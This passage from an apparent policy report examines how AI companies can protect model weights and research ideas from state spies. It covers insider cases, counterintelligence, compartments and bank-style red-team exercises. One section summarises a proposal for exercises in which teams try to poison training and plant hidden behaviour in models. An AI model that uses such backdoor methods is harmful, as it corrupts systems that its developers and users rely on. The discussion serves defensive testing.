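
A company that takes the sceptics seriously would keep improving its defences but also prepare for them to fail. Fake weights and alarms on unusual transfers can help it detect a theft quickly, and it can agree in advance on which officials to call and what to tell them. No one can get a stolen file back, so a warning is useful only if people act on it, for example by postponing the next model or fixing the systems that the stolen one is good at attacking. There may also be no warning. Ladish said that most entries on target lists in leaked NSA records had never been publicly known as attacks. Some precautions therefore have to be in place before anyone knows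 of a theft.

One such precaution is to limit what any single copy can do. A company could leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the weights never contain it. This limit is more durable than safety training, which is little use here, as the Llama 2 example shows. A company could also train separate models for sensitive work such as hacking and keep them in fewer places. This would end arrangements like Anthropic's, in which a widely available model and a restricted one have the same weights. The general model would then be less capable, and customers might choose a competitor's. A skilled thief might also retrain the stolen model on the missing material, although that would take time and data.

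For the most dangerous capabilities, a company could delay training until it can protect the resulting model. Some industry leaders want at least the ability to do this. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are among the signatories of a statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", partly to develop security measures, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

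Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. By the estimates above, that lead is perhaps three to ten months, while SL5 is at least a year and a half away. If Amodei is right, the United States could wait for SL5 only under an agreement that also slowed China. Without one, it could still choose a shorter delay, or one that applied only to models built to automate AI research.

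Even a short delay may be politically difficult. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the GovAI researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from US policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". By that reasoning, no lead would be large enough to justify waiting for better security.

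The case for preparing defenders depends least on which sceptics are right, because the work is useful whether an attacker stole the model, built it or downloaded it. If a frontier model learns to find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, governments and developers can give the people who maintain that software early access to it. Given the lag between frontier and open models, they should assume that anyone will be able to download a similar model within three to ten months, and that a thief may have one sooner. But many organisations take years to replace old equipment, and a vaccine against a new pathogen is much harder to distribute than a software update. In those cases a few months may not be enough, which is a reason to keep the weights from as many people as possible for as long as possible.

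## Can a company find spies among its own staff?

Every defence described so far still gives some people access. Engineers repair the isolated network, two employees approve a sensitive step, and someone carries the encrypted disks between enclaves. A foreign service that controls one of these people has less need to break in. Counterintelligence means finding such people, stopping them and sometimes misleading the service that controls them.

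A company can watch what its staff do at work, but foreign intelligence services do most of their recruiting elsewhere, such as at a conference, in a gym or at a relative's home abroad. Companies are therefore better placed to catch a theft in progress than to learn that a foreign service has recruited an employee.

### How a service gets an insider

An intelligence service can train one of its own people and help them become a strong applicant, sometimes long before it has chosen a target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in RAND's July 2026 report on protecting ideas, call this costly but highly effective. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that, before its November stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and would probably continue to do so. Some of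 these applicants may not be spies. North Korean workers, for example, have taken remote jobs at many US companies under stolen names, largely to earn money for their government.

An intelligence service can instead recruit someone the company already employs. Some people spy for money, as Robert Hanssen of the FBI did for Moscow, and others out of conviction, as the US defence analyst Ana Montes did for Cuba. A service can also gain leverage by persuading an employee to break a minor rule as a favour, then explaining that the favour was a crime and threatening to report it. If an employee's parents live in the service's home country, it can threaten the parents there without approaching the company. Anthropic's filing also warned about pressure on existing staff from both competitors and states.

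AI companies now take seriously the old spying method of romance. According to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian account of a *New York Times* investigation, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division in a New York gym in 2026. She claimed to come from a town near his in California and to share his interest in climbing. He declined dinner, but ran into her near his hotel the next day and reported the coincidence. Google's security team later told him she was very probably a spy.

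A member of that team said suspected cases of this kind had almost doubled in a year, many of them involving AI staff. The increase may partly reflect better reporting, since employees who have heard such stories are more likely to mention a strange encounter. Some companies have discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences.

Spies can also approach people whom a security team would find hard to question. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a woman whom US officials believe is a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Whether or not the allegation is true, few employees would want to investigate the person who runs their company.

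Some insiders reveal secrets without ever agreeing to help a spy, and a background check would find nothing wrong with them. In elicitation, an intelligence officer draws information out of a researcher through ordinary conversation, perhaps by making a slightly wrong technical claim and waiting for a correction. AI researchers are used to discussing their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

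### What a company can do at each stage

Before hiring, a company can confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and previous jobs, and interview them in person. This should catch many false identities. It is much less likely to catch someone whose identity and career are real but who has a hidden obligation to a foreign intelligence service, or who acquires one later.

After hiring, the company can limit what each employee sees. An employee who makes models cheaper to run may not need to know how colleagues train them. These limits reduce the damage even from spies the company never identifies, which makes them more dependable than any attempt to judge loyalty.

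A company can monitor its staff for unusual behaviour, such as opening files unrelated to their jobs. The main problem is that spies are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom work for foreign intelligence services, and its software flags 80 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of everyone else in a year. It would flag four spies and about 50 innocent people, so roughly 93 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. Settings strict enough to catch the fifth spy would also flag many more innocent people.

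Interviews help to sort these cases. A manager may know that the strange download was for a new project, or an employee may admit to a careless shortcut. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend compulsory holidays and rotating duties at their higher security levels, because irregularities are often discovered when the person who normally handles a system is away.

Decoys can help a company find a spy. The company can plant a fake file that raises an alarm when someone opens it, which requires no outside help. It can also set a "canary trap" by giving several people slightly different versions of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Canary traps work well against leaks to the press, but a foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret. The company might then need a government that spies on that service to tell it which version had arrived.

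Once the company has a serious suspect, it has to choose between removing the person's access at once and watching them. Removing access protects the remaining secrets, while waiting may reveal accomplices but gives the spy more time. If the company misjudges the evidence, it could ruin an innocent person's career.

The leading companies are hiring people who have made such decisions before. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to monitor its staff in "internal risk" roles. Its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

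The companies are also changing their buildings. OpenAI has put parts of its offices behind turnstiles and separated its public meeting rooms from its private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These are sensible precautions, but most of what is known about them comes from the companies or people close to them, who have not reported any results. Former officials bring experience and useful contacts, but they no longer have their old legal powers or the right to read current intelligence files.

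### What happened in three cases

#### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a software engineer, worked on the systems that run Google's AI data centres. According to the US indictment, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The first charges concerned more than 500 files. Key4biz reports that a Google employee with ties to China, whom it does not name, copied more than 2,000 files on the company's data-centre network. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China.

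Google first noticed the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after his first upload, when he copied more files during a stay in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Only after he resigned later that month did Google learn that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned his badge for him at a Google building while he was abroad.

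Better monitoring might have caught the theft much earlier without help from the state. But Google could not have searched Ding's home or seized his personal devices, as the FBI did in January 2024, or prosecuted him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a government directed the theft, so the conviction does not establish that an intelligence service had recruited him.

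#### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Investigators say that between 17 August and 16 September 2026 he used an AI productivity tool to ask about the company's meeting rooms, including where employees met outside partners and what meetings one room had that day (Kikar HaShabbat, *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*). Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room around 28 September. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports that he had no authority to attend meetings there.

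Two days later, OpenAI's security team found the thumb-sized device behind a television. The room hosted leadership meetings and briefings for government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). It had no security camera inside, but cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near the room in September, eight times according to Kikar HaShabbat and about 12 according to Ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*.

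OpenAI installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, staff found a bag he had left in another room containing a second recorder, his wallet and his identity card. OpenAI used its own AI models to work out where the device had come from and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. The company handled this competently, identifying a suspect, preserving the evidence and avoiding alerting him too soon.

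The two days, however, cover only the time that one device was in place. At a hearing in November, a prosecutor said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings and alleged that dozens were of OpenAI meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. One of those meetings was with representatives of a foreign government, Key4biz reports. If the prosecutor is right, the recording probably went on for longer than two days. OpenAI could preserve what it found in its own building, but it had no legal power to examine a suspect's private devices without his consent.

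His reason for wanting the recordings remains unclear. Prosecutors have charged him only with illegally intercepting conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. In November they told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage or of work for a foreign government, although they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, who called the matter "no spy story", released him on a $1 million bond.

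The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that prosecutors had earlier opposed Alfozan's release, partly because a member of the Saudi military had booked and paid for a flight for his wife and son. The payment might have been a favour from a relative or friend, and it does not show who, if anyone, wanted the recordings. In December the government asked the judge to return him to custody, citing his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

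#### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, contractors working for data-labelling firms used Anthropic's models without permission, and Anthropic found out only through an outside tip. According to The Next Web, the route they used was open for several weeks, and they could reach Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks.

The vetting problem was larger than this incident. Outside vendors had screened the roughly 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable weapons makers that Anthropic's safety policy considers. The company wrote that, before April 2026, someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. An intelligence service looking for an insider might therefore find a vendor's recruiters much easier to deceive than Anthropic's own.

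Anthropic could fix the flaw, set stricter rules for its vendors and check their work without a government's help. But if the contractors refused to cooperate, it would have needed a government to find out whether any of them had passed information to a foreign intelligence service. Nothing made public suggests that they did.

These cases show that companies can catch insiders who leave digital or physical traces, though sometimes late and with luck. They are much weaker evidence that companies can catch trained agents. Ding kept copying files while his employer was watching him, and the second recorder at OpenAI was in a bag with its alleged owner's identity card. A careful spy who only listened, remembered and passed on the information in conversation would leave far less evidence.

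### Why ideas are harder to hold than weights

At SL2 and above, weights stay on servers, but people have to know the ideas they work on, and usually put them in code, notes and messages too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating ideas completely is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. How exposed an idea is depends on its size, where it exists, how many people need it and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model.

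The RAND team identified 44 ways to steal ideas, 38 of them taken from its earlier work on model weights. Four of the six new ones depend on watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and elicitation. The other two are the knowledge of former employees and training data that attackers have altered so that a model later leaks secrets. A hidden recorder could capture an important technique from a single meeting, though it would be nearly useless for stealing terabytes of weights.

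The number of people with access matters as well. Suppose a foreign service has a 0.1 per cent chance of having recruited any given employee, independently of the others. If 20 people can approve access to the weights, the chance that at least one works for the service is about 2 per cent. If 1,000 researchers know a training technique, the chance is about 63 per cent. Two-person approval does not protect the technique, because one researcher can disclose it alone. Limiting knowledge of it to 50 people would cut the chance to about 5 per cent.

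Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) around compartments, which are groups of people who are allowed to know one set of secrets but not another. The levels correspond to the same five grades of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds for staff and their work |
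|---|---|
| ISL1 | Mostly the basic measures that already protect weights, plus better monitoring of important devices |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, screening of new employees, monitoring of behaviour, spot checks and a ban on personal devices for AI research |
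| ISL4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive ideas, canary traps, reporting of relationships, travel rules and searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent check, no remote work on protected ideas, nobody in more than one top compartment, and housing on site |

The ratings behind these levels come from the judgment of 20 experts, not from data on actual thefts. The experts agreed that people were the main risk but disagreed about the more expensive precautions. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential, though the two groups may have been thinking of different attackers.

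At ISL4, a planted employee should be able to get only one compartment's secrets. This is a more modest aim than finding the employee, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say remains difficult. It would also greatly hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and under ISL5 no one person would be allowed to know all of them.

AI tools can undo the separation if, for example, a coding assistant can search the whole company, because it may reveal a restricted technique to someone who could not have opened the original file. The allegations against Alfozan involve a milder version of this problem, since an internal tool may have saved him from asking colleagues questions about executive meetings that might have raised suspicion. Companies can give each assistant only the permissions of the person using it and treat unusual questions as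 a warning sign.

When researchers leave, a company can remind them of their confidentiality agreements and check what they copied, but it cannot erase what they remember. California, where many AI developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Even an excellent counterintelligence team can therefore protect an idea only for a while, though a few months may be enough if others would soon discover it anyway.

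### What the FBI and a clearance add

A company may monitor its own systems within the law, but it may not tap an employee's private phone. US law also prevents most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, and it generally forbids them to reject applicants because of their national origin, even if they distrust the government of the country where an applicant was born. There are exceptions for some government security requirements.

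The FBI can compare a name with records of foreign intelligence officers, ask allied services about a contact, and get warrants for searches and wiretaps. This information is most useful before a theft, when the employee has not yet done anything strange at work. For example, the FBI may know that someone who works for a foreign intelligence service paid for a conference trip that might look ordinary to the company.

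A security clearance adds a formal investigation before someone gets access to government secrets. Applicants disclose their finances, foreign relatives and travel. Investigators check records and speak to people who know them, and applicants for the most sensitive posts may have to take a lie-detector test. Checks continue after approval, and cleared people have to report many foreign contacts. But a company cannot get an employee cleared merely because it has a valuable model. The employee normally has to be a US citizen and need access to classified information.

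Security clearances have failed badly. Hanssen spied for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, and Montes spied for Cuba for about 16 years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow. All three worked in agencies with far more counterintelligence experience than any AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call cleared staff a more direct but "still imperfect" defence against planted employees.

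Clearances may still be useful despite these failures. Millions of people hold one, and nobody knows how many spies the process has rejected or deterred. It probably works best against applicants whose past contains warning signs that investigators can find, such as large unexplained debts or known contacts with a foreign service. It can do little about an employee who is honest when cleared but changes sides five years later, unless later checks reveal the change.

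The government's capacity to help is also uncertain. Key4biz reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most applicants for security clearances, recorded about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from cleared companies and universities in the 2025 fiscal year. That was about 7 per cent more than the year before. The figure covers many industries and may not include attempts against AI developers without classified contracts.

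The Trump administration has disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, according to the *New York Times* investigation summarised by IANS. The Justice and Commerce departments had created it under President Biden to pursue technology theft and breaches of export rules. It had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024 and had helped coordinate the prosecution of Ding. The White House replied that counterintelligence arrests rose 42 per cent in 2025.

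Both claims can be true, because arrests for all kinds of spying may rise while the government loses a group that specialised in technology. The 42 per cent figure does not show whether AI companies get faster answers about suspicious employees, nor do the strike force's 25 cases show how many thefts it prevented. The FBI still acted within days on OpenAI's referral, but that case came with a recorder, video footage and a named suspect. A referral based only on a vague worry about an applicant would be a harder test of the FBI's speed.

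### The cost of suspicion

AI developers depend heavily on researchers born abroad, many of them in countries whose intelligence services worry the companies. A rule that treated foreign relatives or travel home as signs of disloyalty would affect a large part of the workforce. But these ties can matter in an investigation, because a foreign intelligence service can use them to put pressure on employees. It is difficult for companies to protect employees from that pressure without treating them as if they had given in to it.

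Nationality alone is a poor filter. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example come from one country, and four of the five spies are among them. Dismissing everyone from that country would remove four spies and 496 innocent people, and leave the fifth spy in place. The foreign intelligence service could then recruit someone with a different passport. Montes and Hanssen were both US citizens.

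The United States has experienced the wider damage. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department pursued economic espionage but also brought cases against academics over undisclosed Chinese links. Some of those cases collapsed, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen. In a later survey of about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the share among all such academics may be lower, but losing even a much smaller share of them would seriously harm AI research.

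Suspicion can also weaken security directly, by discouraging employees from reporting approaches or threats. Google learned about the woman in the gym because its engineer reported her. An employee whose parents have been threatened has even more reason to ask for help, but will hesitate if the likely result is losing access, a job or a visa. Companies therefore need to give employees a confidential way to report pressure and should promise, where they can, that prompt reporting will not count against them.

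*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers responded to the OpenAI case by calling for tighter control of employees' access to sensitive information. Such control is fairer than extra scrutiny of one nationality if the same rules apply to everybody, and it also works against spies whose backgrounds look clean. Executives should follow the rules too, since they know the most and can most easily demand exceptions.

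### What would settle it

Companies could start by giving a trusted outside body an anonymous record of every confirmed insider case. Each record would include when the case began, when someone noticed it, and whether the first warning came from monitoring, a colleague, an outsider or the government. If FBI warnings exposed most of the serious cases, companies would need more help. If the evidence was in logs that companies already held but had not examined, they should improve their internal work first. Exercises in which testers pose as disloyal staff could measure how quickly a company notices known behaviour, though they cannot reproduce a real recruitment.

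A second test would measure what secret government files add to private vetting. Companies could make a government check a lawful condition of certain sensitive jobs, then complete their own vetting and record their judgement before receiving the government's. Only the totals would need to be published. A trial with volunteers would be much less useful, because a spy would be unlikely to volunteer. The test would also have to be large. If one employee in 1,000 works for a foreign service, a sample of 500 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no spy.

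Comparing independent searches could give a rough idea of how many spies they both miss. Suppose a group of companies finds eight confirmed spies, the FBI separately finds five, and two people are on both lists. The FBI has then found a quarter of the companies' eight. If it also found about a quarter of all the spies, there would be around 20, of whom the two searches found 11 and missed about nine. The estimate would probably be too low, because a well-trained spy who can hide from one search is also more likely to hide from the other.

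## Who can test defences the way a state would attack them?

A company that isolates its network and vets its staff may still not know whether either precaution would stop a foreign intelligence service. One way to find out is state-level red teaming, in which an authorised team imitates such a service and targets the company's networks, buildings and people. AI developers also use "red teaming" to mean trying to make a model say or do harmful things.

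Nevo wanted the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. Whether companies need government hackers depends on what those hackers would find that a private team would miss. Much of the public evidence on such tests comes from banks and nuclear plants, which have undergone them for years.

### More than a penetration test

In an ordinary penetration test, a security firm looks for technical faults, often in one system at a time. The European Central Bank (ECB) maintains rules for a more ambitious test, called TIBER-EU. According to its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), penetration tests are useful but do not show how a whole organisation, including its people and procedures, would cope with a targeted attack. When Britain introduced its own programme for banks, CBEST, Ian Glover, president of the testers' professional body CREST, said existing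 tests gave good assurance against traditional attacks but did not address more sophisticated ones on critical assets (IT Pro, *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*).

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether anyone could copy its model weights. A penetration tester might examine the software staff use to access the model and report three faults. A state-level team would be told only to copy the weights and would choose its own route. It might spend two months learning which suppliers have remote access, who cleans the building and which engineers talk about their work online. It could then combine a minor software fault with a false identity at the front desk, although neither would have been enough alone.

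The defenders must not know about the test. Someone who expects an attack this month will study every alarm, so a test announced in advance measures the company at its best. Under TIBER-EU, everyone outside a small "control team", including staff at the company's suppliers, counts as a defender and is not told about the test.

Zero-days are harder to imitate, because few testing firms would use up anything so expensive on a client. Under CBEST, if the preparation uncovers a serious fault, the company may fix it at once, and the testers can later simulate it so that the repair does not disadvantage them. An AI developer could treat zero-days the same way, by giving the testers the access a zero-day would have given them and letting them continue from there. This would test the remaining defences, but not whether anyone would have noticed the zero-day in use.

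### One exercise from start to finish

Britain's financial regulators have used CBEST tests since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. A test takes 9 to 12 months on average. The Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* suggests about six weeks for setup, ten for gathering intelligence, 14 for the attack and four for closing the test. That totals roughly eight months, so most tests evidently overrun the suggested timetable. An AI developer could follow much the same steps.

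The exercise would begin with a control team of a few senior people and a code name, so that a stray email wouldn't reveal which company was about to be attacked. The team would then set "flags", or objectives for the attackers. One flag might be to move a dummy file the size of the model weights out of the protected network. Others might be to make a harmless change to a copy of the training data, or to leave a switched-off recorder in an executive meeting room.

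Testers also need legal authority. A CBEST test cannot go ahead until the company confirms that it has suitable contracts with the testers. The testers must have permission for every system they attack, or they might break the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking. A company can give permission only for what it controls, so its cloud provider and landlord would have to agree too. The ECB recommends that companies write a right to test into their contracts with technology suppliers. However, an employer can't consent on behalf of an employee's family, whom a foreign intelligence service could target without permission.

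A separate intelligence firm then studies the company as an attacker would and writes scenarios based on real groups. The company helps by describing its structure and systems, because real attackers, as the Bank of England points out, may have months to prepare and don't observe the legal and ethical limits that bind the testers. Knowledge of internal networks is often the hardest to obtain lawfully.

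Suppose the team tricks a contractor out of a password and reaches the office network, but after five weeks still can't enter the enclave that holds the weights. The control team could then let it continue from the account of an engineer who has secretly agreed to help. CBEST encourages using real accounts and devices in such insider scenarios. In the ninth week the attackers reach the dummy file and start to move it. An alarm goes off, but the analyst on duty mistakes the transfer for a routine backup and notices the error only three days later.

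The control team can halt the test whenever the test threatens to cause damage. For an AI developer, reasons to stop would include any danger to the real weights or to a training run, and signs that a real intruder was active. In some scenarios the testers stop once they reach a position from which they could do damage. The control team also includes people who receive the defenders' reports of serious incidents, so it can prevent a call to the police without revealing the test. This arrangement means the control team might mistake a real spy for one of the testers, so the testers need to keep an exact record of what they do, which the control team can check against each alarm.

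Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through the attack together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on these joint sessions requires them to take place within ten weeks of the end of the attack, which must last at least 12 weeks. They can also discuss routes that the attackers had no time to try. The company then writes a repair plan. In the example, it might retrain the analyst, but it should also ask why a theft and a backup looked alike on the screen. The repair is complete only when another team has tried the same route and failed.

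### What tests of banks and nuclear plants have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests from that year. The attackers testers most often imitated included highly capable state services, organised criminals and malicious insiders. In total, 469 of the testers' tactics succeeded, or about 36 per test. This shows that testers found many openings, but the summary does not report how many teams reached their final targets, so the figure can't establish whether they could have brought down a bank.

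Most of the faults were ordinary. Companies had not installed security updates, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks did little to check who was calling. Networks lacked internal barriers, and monitoring systems missed the early stages of attacks. A competent criminal could exploit all of these, so the published weaknesses suggest that the teams imitating states seldom needed capabilities that only a state has.

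These faults have also persisted. In 2024, ten years after CBEST began, the Bank of England wrote that the tests' findings highlighted the importance of basic "cyber hygiene", and the 2025 summary repeats much of that advice. The tests may cover different institutions each year, so individual banks may still have improved. But if an industry with a long history of regulation and testing still has faults like these, AI developers that have grown very quickly probably have some of them too.

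The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial companies selected by authorities to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). TIBER-EU explains how to carry out the test, but only DORA and its technical standards are binding, as the ECB (2025) stresses in a guide for banks. The test has no pass or fail result. At the end, an official signs a statement that the test followed the rules, and a bank with very poor defences could still receive one.

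The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each US nuclear plant to be able to defeat a defined attacker, called the design basis threat, and stages mock assaults to test whether it can. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors study the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then design scenarios around its possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of the US special forces. A mock attacking force uses simulated weapons and explosives to try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards fights the mock attackers while another continues to protect the plant.

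| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | US nuclear exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | An accredited private firm | Normally an outside private firm | A mock assault force following the NRC's scenarios |
| Do defenders know? | No | No | Yes |
| Main target | Live computer systems, with staff and suppliers | The same | Guards, barriers and safety equipment |
| Notable limits | Physical attacks may be out of scope | No blackmail, threats or bribes | No attacker stronger than the design basis threat |
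| Result | Findings and a repair plan | The same, plus a statement that the test followed the rules | A graded verdict |

In 2025 the NRC held 33 mock-assault exercises and judged 30 effective, meaning that the guards carried out their protective strategy properly. Two were ineffective, and one was "marginal" because the guards prevented the worst outcome but the attackers disabled some of the equipment first. From 2018 to 2025 eight exercises were ineffective, never more than two a year. The NRC classed the shortcomings behind all eight as having very low security significance, so a plant's owner does not necessarily face serious consequences when its guards lose a mock assault.

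These results look much better than the banks', but the two programmes measure different things. The guards know that an exercise is coming and which attacker they have to defeat, while a bank's defenders know neither. The mock assaults also provide little evidence about computer security. In 2025, cybersecurity inspections made up only about 9 per cent of the security inspections completed at nuclear power plants but produced 41 of the 61 findings. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programmes mature.

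The nuclear programme also shows how a government can weaken a test over time. Congress and the president have told the NRC to work more efficiently, and the agency has approved changes intended partly to reduce the burden on plant owners. After the 2026–2028 cycle, it plans to stop running the assaults and instead observe a single exercise run by the plant's owner. Owners may learn more from exercises they design themselves, but they have an interest in avoiding the scenario they fear most, and an observer may not know what they left out.

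### Private firms, institutes and intelligence agencies

Private firms already run these tests, and they can start at an AI developer as soon as both sides sign a contract. They can work across borders and, unlike intelligence agencies, have no interest in keeping a flaw secret to use for spying. Their main weakness is that the company they attack also pays them. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme deals with this by requiring testers to tell the regulator if a bank leaves vulnerable systems out of the test, warns its defenders or presses for a more favourable report. The Bank also strongly encourages banks to change firms between tests, which brings in new methods and makes cosy relationships less likely. AI developers have no equivalent regulator, so they would need another outside body to receive such complaints.

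A research institute such as RAND would be better suited to designing and judging tests than to carrying them out. It could employ people with security clearances, turn secret intelligence into realistic scenarios and apply the same standard to every company. This work wouldn't require a large team of hackers, and the institute would have less commercial reason to please the developer.

An intelligence agency that watches a foreign service may know things other testers cannot learn, such as how that service combines hacking with human agents and how long it is willing to wait. But the agency has good reasons to hold back its best methods. A well-defended company records everything that happens on its network, so using a secret technique there gives the defenders a copy of it. They will want to fix the flaw it exploits, and the agency would then lose a tool it may be using abroad. If a foreign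 spy works at the company, that spy's service may learn the technique too.

A company may also be reluctant to let the agency in. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software might want to keep it secret, leaving the company's customers exposed. Foreign customers may wonder whether the government hackers did more than test the defences. Officials who wanted to put pressure on a developer could also use a report that lists its weaknesses. Anthropic has particular reason to be careful after its dispute with the government over military uses of its models.

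Some of this distrust is avoidable. Before banks send CBEST reports to the regulator, they remove personal information and technical details such as system names, so the regulator learns what went wrong without learning how the network is laid out. An AI developer could insist that testers use a dummy file in place of real weights, and that the agency promise in writing to disclose every flaw it finds. If the agency refused to make that promise, the company would know that it might keep some flaws secret.

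Combining government intelligence with private testers can get around part of the secrecy problem. In CBEST's early years, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, added its own controlled threat data to the work of private intelligence firms, according to FinTech Futures' *CBEST will help UK financial institutions lead in IT security*. Private testers then carried out the attack. An agency could similarly help AI developers by telling a cleared private team which approaches a foreign service favours and where it would probably get in. The agency would not have to hand over hacking tools, because the control team could grant the testers the access those tools would provide.

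### A proposal for exercises led by the intelligence agencies

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, June 2026) proposed a different kind of mixed team. It is mainly about tampering with models, not theft. An attacker who wants to plant hidden behaviour in a model usually has to break into the developer's systems and then alter the training without anyone noticing. Few people are good at both, so Banerjee and Aarne would test the two stages separately. Teams from the US intelligence community would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private specialists such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would start with some level of access and try to corrupt a model.

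The private teams would work on separate test systems, because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars of computing. In the first round they would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would take these advantages away one by one, which would show how much protection a developer needs before its defenders can catch the attack. Banerjee and Aarne are not sure a test system is realistic enough. They also don't know how to test the poisoning of a model's earliest training data. Later training might remove the planted behaviour, and if it didn't, the developer might have to start again.

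The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. From the third year, it could become compulsory for frontier developers with large federal contracts and those the government designates as critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified, with anonymised lessons shared among the participants. Classification would keep the findings from attackers but could also keep them from the engineers who have to make the repairs, many of whom have no security clearance. The programme would therefore need to produce repair instructions that uncleared staff could read.

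The model for the programme is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 Defense Department exercise. An NSA team simulated coordinated attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure and found the defences inadequate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, adds that the exercise showed the response was poorly coordinated and led to the creation of Cyber Command's forerunner. IFP cites the same precedent for its own $250 million pilot, in which DARPA would help choose attacking and defending teams to work on hidden behaviour in AI models. About 80 per cent of the programme's work would go to outside organisations.

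The 1997 exercise supports government-led testing less clearly than both proposals suggest. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the NSA team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. An agency can therefore run a very useful test without revealing its secrets, which should make agencies more willing to take part. But this also suggests that a skilled private team with the same tools could have found many of the same faults. The NSA's name may have mattered most afterwards, in persuading the military to act on the results.

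In 2026, US intelligence agencies took part in a test in which Anthropic's Mythos attacked the government's own systems. The agencies and at least one frontier developer can therefore work together on a sensitive test, but the developer might still refuse to let government hackers onto its own network.

### What a failed attack proves

Testers who reach the dummy weights have shown that a route exists, but the company learns much less if they fail. If the attacks are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common way to interpret n failures is to rule out every value of p that would make them less than 5 per cent likely. The highest remaining value, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

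| Attacks, all of which failed | Highest chance of success not ruled out |
|---|---|
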